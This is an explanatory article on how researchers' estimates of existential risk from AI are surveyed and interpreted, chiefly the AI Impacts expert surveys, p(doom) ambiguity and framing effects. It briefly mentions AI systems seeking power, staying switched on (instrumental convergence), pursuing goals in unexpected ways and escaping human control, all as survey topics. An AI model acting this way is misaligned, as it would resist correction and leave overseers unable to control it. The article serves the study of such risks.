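# What AI researchers think about AI's benefits and existential risk, and how their views are measured

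## What is asked of AI researchers, and how opinion is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how more advanced AI will affect humanity. Many expect large benefits, such as cures for diseases and an end to scarcity. Some think AI may well kill everyone, and many researchers take both possibilities seriously. For more than a decade, survey teams, forecasting organisations and journalists have tried to measure these views, often by asking researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is.

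Estimates of existential risk from AI range from effectively zero, according to Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, to 99%, according to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Field (2025) began with this contrast in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which surveyed 111 AI experts. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gives human extinction at least a 10% chance, a figure he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A researcher can therefore give an estimate near the bottom of the scale and still be alarmed.

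Such figures reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew more than 110 million views. Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier company, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. To compare two of these numbers, a reader needs to know what outcome and period each one covers, what conditions it depends on, and whose judgment it is.

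### Outcomes, periods and conditions

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Permanence matters more than the death toll. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" only for disasters that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, but it was catastrophic in this sense because Europe recovered. If AI systems held all power and people could never take it back, that would be existential even if nobody died early.

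P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People use the term loosely, and King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed some of the events it can refer to: AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years, or soon after machines reach general human ability, or soon after they far exceed it. The probability of each event depends on a different disputed question. Someone who doubts that today's language models can ever reach general ability may still accept that a far more capable system would be hard to control.

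A commenter on King's essay illustrated the ambiguity with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Both expect AI to take power from humanity, and neither worries much that it will kill everyone. Alice says 90% because she counts the loss of power as doom, while Bob says 5% because he counts only extinction. They expect the same future, and their numbers obscure their actual disagreement, which is about whether having AI would be worth losing power.

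Survey designers deal with this by stating the outcome in the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines need only be feasible, even if employers have not adopted them. An older and looser definition of HLMI, from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, requires only that machines can do most human professions as well as a typical person, so forecasts made under the two definitions are not interchangeable.

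Researchers sometimes ask respondents to assume that a technology will exist. The answers are then conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of an outcome if the technology exists. In one question, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asked how good or bad its long-run effects would be. A respondent who thinks HLMI is dangerous but unlikely can give a high probability of bad effects under that assumption and a low one without it.

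A researcher's answers can differ widely and still be consistent. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist and, if it does, a 25% chance that it leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The researcher expects no AI catastrophe without HLMI, and thinks that if a catastrophe does happen, there is a 25% chance that it will be extinction before 2100.

| Event | Working | Answer |
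|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if HLMI exists | Stated directly | 25% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI, ever | 0.80 × 0.25 | 20% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.20 × 0.25 | 5% |

The same person can truthfully report 25%, 20% or 5%, depending on the question, without changing their beliefs. But the probability they give for extinction by 2100 can't consistently be higher than the one they give for extinction or disempowerment at any time, because the second includes the first.

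Press reports easily lose these distinctions. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10% "within the next decade". Fortune (2026) called this close to the 10% that the typical respondent gave in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The survey question had no end date and counted disempowerment as well as extinction, so Hubinger's claim is much stronger. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger but gave the deadline as 2030, about six years earlier than "within the next decade" would ordinarily mean.

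Another condition, which most questions leave out, is what people do about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to p(doom) partly for this reason. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* proposes asking instead for the minimum policy that a person thinks would prevent extinction. Two researchers who both say 20% would give very different advice if one chose that number because the problem looks easy and the other because governments look likely to step in.

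In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that definitions explain some of the disagreement about timing and risk. Better definitions would not end it, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

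### What a probability of extinction means

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction caused by AI at 10% is stating a degree of belief, which philosophers call a subjective probability. The event seems to that person about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no extinctions caused by AI to count. Two people can hold different subjective probabilities without either having made a mistake in arithmetic.

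Degrees of belief can still be good or bad, and the usual test is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The test needs many forecasts with known results. Sarma and colleagues point out that there are none for human-level AI. Extinction could never produce a series of results to check. A good record on other questions is some evidence of judgment, but it may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

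Shendruk concludes that a p(doom) figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That is a fair description of where the numbers come from, but it does not show that the risk is small, because a figure of 0.01% would need data just as much. Grace and colleagues make a modest case for surveying researchers anyway. Their respondents are not trained forecasters, but they know the technology, and decisions about AI have to rest on educated guesses of some kind.

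Another commenter on King's essay suggested reading the guesses as odds to see how rough they are. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If those odds are wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the probability could be as low as about 1% or as high as about 53%. That range is wide, but it still excludes both LeCun's position and Yampolskiy's.

A bigger survey does not necessarily give a better estimate of the risk. Surveying more researchers measures their average opinion more precisely, but it brings that average closer to the truth only if individual errors tend to cancel. They will not cancel if most researchers share the same mistaken assumption.

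### Whose judgment

News reports often speak of "AI researchers" as one body. At least three groups go by that name.

The large surveys reach people who publish peer-reviewed papers at major AI conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. These researchers know how the technology works, but many have read little about catastrophic risk. In Field's sample, 70% of academics had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

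Staff of frontier companies see new models before the public does and know what their employers plan to build next. Their careers, and often their money, also depend on the result. Most evidence of their views comes from those who chose to speak. Fortune reported that more than 1,300 staff signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The worry behind such letters is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one.

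AI safety specialists, who study how advanced systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, know the arguments about these risks best. But many entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious, so their concern is partly a cause of their expertise.

Field's survey asked respondents how far they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. The industry group included engineers and researchers from across the industry, so its average is weak evidence of views at frontier companies.

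The groups also overlap. Nanda works on AI safety at a frontier company and is among the respondents whom Grace and colleagues thanked by name, so the same opinion could appear in studies of all three groups.

"Leading researcher" is even harder to define, and each study has to set its own rule. Grace and colleagues invited anyone who had published at one of six top venues in 2022, which includes a doctoral student with one paper but excludes a company scientist who published nothing that year. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, published in 2016, included a "TOP100" list among its invitees. Field required one peer-reviewed paper or a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning job. Journalists tend to go by prizes, job titles and fame. These rules select different people, and none requires them to have thought hard about extinction.

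### From a list of names to a percentage

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from which it draws its respondents. Grace and colleagues built theirs from about 21,800 names on published papers and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. The results can directly represent only people on such a list.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. In this case 2,778 people did, or 15% of those with working addresses. A low rate distorts the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. This is called non-response bias, and inviting more people does not fix it. For example, people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, or people who find the subject silly may delete the invitation. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague for this reason, and offered $50 to everyone who took part.

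A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is put rather than by its content. Researchers who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave much earlier dates than researchers who estimated the probability that it would exist by fixed years, although both groups were describing the same expectation.

The answers are then summarised as a single number, such as the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) or the mean (the arithmetic average). If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% but the mean is 16%, because the one very high answer raises only the mean. The real data are similarly skewed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed 1,321 answers to the main extinction question of Grace and colleagues and found a median of 5% and a mean of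 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. "The typical researcher says 5%" and "researchers say 16% on average" are therefore both correct descriptions of the same dataset.

### Kinds of evidence

Surveys of published authors are the best source on how opinion is distributed across the research field and, when the question wording stays the same, on how it changes over time. They are a poor source on why researchers hold their views.

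Attitude surveys ask what people worry about or want done, without asking for probabilities. In a survey described in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most. That is compatible with a median probability of 5%, since a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about how companies and governments use AI now. On policy, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

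Forecasting panels bring together specialists and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Participants see each other's reasoning and can revise their forecasts. Panels are well suited to testing whether argument and evidence bring people's views closer together, and organisers can score the short-range forecasts once the outcomes are known.

Interviews are a good way to find out why researchers disagree. Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022, and Field later reviewed 42 of the transcripts to find the most common objections to worrying about AI risk, then turned them into statements for the survey. Interviewers can also find out what a person means by "catastrophe", which they couldn't learn from a percentage alone.

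Public statements, such as open letters, resignation posts and remarks to journalists, show what people were willing to endorse under their own names, and when. They are often the only evidence of what senior staff at frontier companies think. But the people who make them are self-selected, so counting signatures doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

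## The repeated survey of published AI authors

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time contacting people who had recently published at top AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", reports the newest results, from the 2024 wave. "Sooner than we thought" suggests that expected dates for human-level AI have moved closer again. These results were still "coming soon" when Grace wrote the *FAQ* on the survey's methods in late October 2025, so the answers were at least ten months old when they were published.

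The 2023 wave was larger, with 2,778 respondents. Its organisers have released the questions, the anonymised answers and a peer-reviewed analysis by Grace and colleagues, which appeared in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. Respondents took the survey in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so their answers don't reflect later progress in AI.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had run a similar survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked four groups of experts for the years by which HLMI, which they defined more loosely, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean for the 50% date was 2081 because some respondents chose very distant years, and the survey allowed any year up to 5000.

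AI Impacts has kept nearly all of its questions the same since 2016, which makes its own waves easier to compare.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
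| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than those in 2016 and were less hopeful about an extremely good result. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad result did not change.

### Invitations, payment and random assignment

In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, because another survey team was using the other half of the addresses. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from those two conferences, three more (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Widening the pool seems to have made little difference to the results. Grace and colleagues found that 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and that their 50% date for HLMI was within about three months of the other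 respondents' date.

The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it included the names and affiliations of some of the organisers and links to earlier waves, so a recipient who looked into it could guess some of the questions.

The team first tested whether offering payment would raise the response rate. It put the addresses in random order, offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003, and compared the two groups over four days. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to all invitees, including the unpaid group. Respondents could choose a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. The survey took about 16 minutes, and non-respondents got several reminders.

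Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on AI risk, paid for the survey. In response to the suspicion that this could bias the results, AI Impacts says that much of the money, around $100,000, went to respondents to attract a broader sample.

Asking everyone every question would have taken far too long, so the survey software chose a random subset for each person. Everyone got the question about dividing 100% among five outcomes. Each respondent also got one of three questions about extinction, and forecast dates for only four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel.

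This explains why some questions have few answers. Only 655 people answered the question about extinction within 100 years, because about three-quarters of respondents never saw it. The three versions together received 2,637 answers, or 95% of everyone who took part, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Each random subset is a fair sample of all the respondents, though a smaller sample gives a less precise result.

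Random assignment also makes the survey an experiment on wording. Chance decides who sees which version of a question, so a large gap between the answers must come from the wording rather than from differences between respondents.

To find out how people understood the new questions, the team asked AI researchers and students to think aloud as they answered them. It also registered its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. After the survey closed, it removed logically inconsistent forecasts, such as those that gave HLMI a lower chance of existing by 2070 than by 2040.

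### Dates for HLMI and what comes after it

The forecast of 2047 is the year when the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not the date that the typical respondent named. Each person supplied three points, for example a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fitted a smooth rising curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, then averaged the probabilities from all the curves at each future date.

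An average like this can hide deep disagreement. Suppose half of a group is sure that HLMI will exist by 2035 and the other half is sure it will not arrive until 2100. The average curve jumps to 50% in 2035 and stays there for 65 years, although nobody in the group would give a 50% chance for any year. Real respondents were less certain, but their forecasts varied widely. Grace and colleagues warn that the narrower error band around the 2023 forecast comes from the larger sample, not from greater agreement among researchers.

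The average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In the 2022 wave, those dates were 2029 and 2060. The 50% date moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. These forecasts all assume that science continues without major disruption. They also depend heavily on wording, since respondents asked about automating every occupation, instead of every task, gave a 50% date of 2116.

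The survey also covered recursive self-improvement. If AI systems that can do every task quickly produce much better ones, people will have less time to notice and correct mistakes. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 299 respondents judged an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought the argument was probably right, 24% gave it roughly even odds and 47% thought it was probably wrong.

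Another 298 people estimated the chance of a dramatic speed-up, for example by a factor of ten, after HLMI exists. The median was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians over the same periods were 10% and 60%. The typical respondent therefore expected a very large change, but one that would take longer than two years. The 2016 medians were the same, except that the 60% figure was 50%.

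About 61% of respondents thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a leading system's choices. 82% thought it likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The team asked about eleven such traits, and only taking actions to gain power had a median answer below even odds. That trait is central to a prominent argument for extinction risk, so doubt about it may be one reason many respondents expected surprising AI systems but still gave extinction a low probability.

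### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

In the survey's broadest question about benefits and harms, respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These range from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). AI Impacts received 2,704 answers in 2023.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Mean | Median |
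|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| More good than bad | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| More bad than good | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, so they can serve as the group's forecast. In that forecast, the two good outcomes have a combined probability of 52% and the two bad ones 27%, and an extremely good outcome is about two and a half times as likely as an extremely bad one. The medians add up to only 75% because each is the middle answer for one outcome, and the five need not come from the same respondent.

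Individual respondents usually expressed both hope and worry. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, while 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% still gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance.

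Of the 68.3% of respondents who were net optimists, 48.4% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about 33% of all respondents held both views. Most of the 57.8% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were therefore also net optimists. AI Impacts similarly concludes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists.

About 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave them at least 25%.

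The survey collected less detail about hopes than about fears. Respondents got one of three versions of a further question about extinction, but no matching question about the best outcome. Readers cannot tell from the answers whether a researcher who gave 60% to "extremely good" was thinking of cures for most diseases, an end to poverty or something stranger.

Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability given to extremely good outcomes fell from 20% to 10%, while the median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, as AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* noted. From 2022 to 2023, neither median changed, but the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. A median can stay the same despite such changes when many people choose the same round number. On the 2023 questions about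 extremely bad outcomes and extinction, 5% was both the 45th percentile and the median, according to AI Impacts' figures.

In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues separately surveyed 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, using similar answer options. Grace and colleagues quote the median answers as 20% for extremely good outcomes and 2% for extremely bad ones. The 2% is lower than the 5% median in the repeated survey, which has also drawn on authors from those two conferences.

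### Three questions about extinction

"Extremely bad" could include disasters that fall short of extinction, so the survey also asks about extinction more directly, in three versions of a question. All three cover permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause either one. The control version asks for the probability that either will happen because humans are unable to control advanced AI systems. The dated version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one.

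The 2016 survey had no equivalent of the control version or the other two, so only answers to the five-outcome question can be compared with that year's.

| Question | 2016 median | 2022 answers | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 answers | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | – | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control version | – | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
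| Dated version | – | – | – | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" in the five-outcome question | 5% | 559 | 5% | 14% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Fortune compared Evan Hubinger's estimate with a figure of 10%, which appears to be the 2022 median for the control version of the question, answered by 162 people. The general version's median that year was 5%. A journalist can therefore cite the same survey to report that the typical researcher in 2022 gave AI a 5% chance of causing such a catastrophe, or a 10% chance.

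The higher answers to the control version are odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route should not be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so the difference is probably due to the wording.

Adding a 100-year deadline to the question lowered the mean by less than two percentage points and left the median unchanged. This could be because most respondents who expect a catastrophe expect it within a century, because they already had roughly that period in mind when the question gave no deadline, or because they paid little attention to the deadline.

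Answers to the two repeated questions barely changed between 2022 and 2023. The mean for the general version rose by half a percentage point, which is well within chance error. The 149 answers in 2022 had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 22.1 points, so the standard error of their mean was about 1.8 points. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell over the same period, so whether researchers became less worried during ChatGPT's first year depends on which question one looks at.

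The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general version, 51% for the control version and 41% for the dated one. All three shares are higher than the 38% who gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes, even though that category is broader and its question assumes that HLMI will exist. People seem to give lower numbers when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes.

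Academics and industry researchers both gave extinction a median probability of 5%. The median was 10% among respondents with a first degree from Asia, compared with 5% among those with first degrees from Europe and North America. Seniority made little difference to answers on extremely bad outcomes. Among authors with more than 1,000 citations, 59% gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of the whole sample.

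Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median of 9%, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a subject may improve a forecast, but that people may also think about AI risk because they are already worried. Their appendix is inconsistent about the size of this difference. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought most about AI's social impact gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but in the next, the median for respondents who had "thought more" is only 5%. Both figures can't be right if they describe the same people.

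The extinction results are good evidence that serious concern about the danger extends beyond a few outsiders, but much weaker evidence about how large the risk is. AI Impacts says a main reason for running the survey is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk.

### Nearer concerns and support for safety research

In another part of the 2023 survey, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% calling it a "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The next highest shares were for large-scale manipulation of public opinion (79%), dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses (73%), authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%), and worsening economic inequality (71%).

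The remaining scenarios included biased AI systems, people spending less time with one another, and automation that leaves most people without economic power. The last of these was a substantial or extreme concern for 47% of respondents. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share of respondents who called it an extreme concern. For each scenario, more than 30% of respondents reported substantial or extreme concern.

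Grace and colleagues note that a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the question does not separate these reasons. The ranking is therefore compatible with the extinction estimates.

Of the 671 respondents who answered a question about concerns over future AI, 55% said that these concerns were due to misunderstandings of AI research either almost entirely or to a large extent. This does not necessarily contradict the extinction results, because the question did not specify whose concerns, or which ones. A researcher can believe that the public misunderstands how AI could go wrong and still think that it could.

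The survey then asked respondents about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell says that a machine that pursues a goal very effectively will often push things the goal leaves out to extremes, and people may care about some of those things. He compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for rather than what he wanted. Of about 1,300 respondents, 54% thought the argument described a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 5% said it was not a real problem. A majority (57%) also thought it was harder than other problems in AI.

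Respondents were much less sure that researchers should prioritize the problem now, though many accepted that it is important and difficult. About 31% thought such work more valuable today than work on other AI problems, 39% thought it about as valuable and 30% less valuable.

Support for safety research in general was much stronger. In 2023, 34% of respondents wanted society to give it much more priority, 36% wanted somewhat more, and only 8% wanted less. The combined 70% who wanted more was up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT was released.

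The survey defined safety research broadly, as any AI research that mainly aims to reduce risks rather than to make systems more capable. Its examples included work on long-term existential risks, on making AI systems easier to interpret, and on policies to spread AI's benefits. Half of the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, which made no significant difference to their answers. Because the definition was so broad, the 70% could easily include people who worry about unreliable medical software and give no thought to extinction.

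## How wording, format and averaging change the answers

Changes in wording moved the dates Grace and colleagues collected by as much as 69 years. They moved AI researchers' extinction probabilities by only a few percentage points, but in one experiment on members of the public, the median probability fell by a factor of 600,000. The choice of averaging method can also change the final figure.

### Every task or every occupation

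In the 2023 survey, 1,714 respondents forecast the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that can do every task. Another 774 forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

The date when machines can do every job should not be later than the date when they can do every task, because jobs consist of tasks. Machines that can do all of a surgeon's tasks, such as making incisions and advising patients, can do the surgeon's job. Both groups were also told to consider what is feasible, not what employers adopt. Yet the date for jobs was more than 60 years later in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

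*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the unprocessed answers, which already show the gap between tasks and occupations. Respondents who estimated when the chance would reach 50% gave a median of 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Those who estimated the probability within 20 years gave a median of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group first forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just thought of a very hard case may well give a later date. Some respondents may also have overlooked the instruction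 to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the 2116 forecast as requiring economic deployment.

Works that report the survey's forecasts usually give only the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the survey and found seven that reported either forecast. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations.

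Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier, which is about a fifth of the 69-year gap. The forecast for occupations also moved earlier, by 48 years, so the direction of the shift is more trustworthy than either date.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

For all the date questions, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. A person who expects a 50% chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" in the first format and "50%" in the second.

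Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight, so the published date of 2047 combines forecasts of about 2040 and about 2057.

People who named years also predicted earlier dates than people who gave probabilities when the questions were narrower. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%. Among people who named years, about 85% said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

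One possible reason is that a list of periods stretching to 40 or 50 years suggests that the event could easily take that long. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compared the two formats more generally, using simulated data and 1,147 people who completed five surveys. In the simulation, questions with fixed probabilities could recover differences in forecasting skill. That makes the format useful for finding good forecasters, but it doesn't show that the earlier dates the format produces for HLMI are right.

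Sarma and colleagues estimate that this kind of framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17 years here. But even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so the choice of format can't account for the move towards earlier dates.

### Loss of control, extinction and disempowerment

The median answer to the control question, about catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI, was 10%, against 5% for the general question, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version; the inconsistency is between two random groups, of 661 and 1,321 people. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The means were 19.4% and 16.2%, and random assignment alone would produce a gap that large (3.2 percentage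 points, with a standard error of about 1.2) less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 means differed in the same direction.

The medians make the effect look bigger than it was, because most of the distribution hardly changed. About 51% of the control group gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of the general group. Because people favour round numbers, that small difference was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%.

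At least one of the two wordings must have distorted the answers. Mentioning loss of control may have raised estimates by making a catastrophe easier to imagine. Alternatively, "future AI advances" may have been so vague that people left out some dangers they would have counted if reminded of them. The survey can't show which explanation is correct, because the right answer is unknown.

This complicates an argument in AI Impacts' FAQ. It says that if people give at least 5% to a narrower event, such as a catastrophe within 100 years, the group must give at least 5% to a catastrophe of any kind at any time. The same reasoning, applied to the control question alone, would give a minimum of 10%. But the 1,321 people who answered the broader question directly gave a median of 5%. The argument holds only if different random groups answer consistently, and on this topic they did not.

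All three versions also combine two outcomes, "human extinction" and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Two people could therefore both answer 10% even if one gave extinction a 1% chance and the other gave it 9%, with disempowerment making up the rest.

AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. It now lists the resulting ambiguity among the survey's most serious limitations. It suspects that literal extinction makes up a small part of the total, because some respondents wrote in other disasters and AI researchers often seem more worried about those, but this evidence is mostly anecdotal. Either way, a headline that says researchers give extinction a 5% chance is inaccurate, because the question didn't ask about extinction alone.

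### Percentages and "1 in X"

Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in 2023. Alongside a tournament on existential risk, they surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then estimated the chance of each catastrophe by 2100 as a "1-in-X" chance, filling in the value of X.

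| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Both falls are by a factor of almost a million. According to the second set of answers, AI is a hundred times less likely to wipe out humanity this century than lightning is to kill a given person.

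Karger discussed possible reasons in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People rarely deal with tiny probabilities and may not feel the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. People used to percentages can also take 15% to mean simply "probably not". Karger recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%.

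The examples may also have lowered the answers. The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show how much each contributed. When the team later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several participants chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have sincerely meant that the outcome was as unlikely as anything they could be shown, without estimating its probability.

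*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers misunderstand the "1 in X" format, taking 1 in 700 to be likelier than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. A participant who made that mistake could have entered a very large X to mean a very high risk. The coin and lightning examples should have prevented most such errors, so the mistake probably explains little of the fall.

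The experiment doesn't show that the lower figures are more accurate. Avital Morris, in a 2023 post written with the institute, said that people usually treat very small chances as zero but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them. The only way to find out which format works better is to try both on events with known frequencies. Karger did this informally with the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first put the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so in this case an example raised the estimate and made it more accurate.

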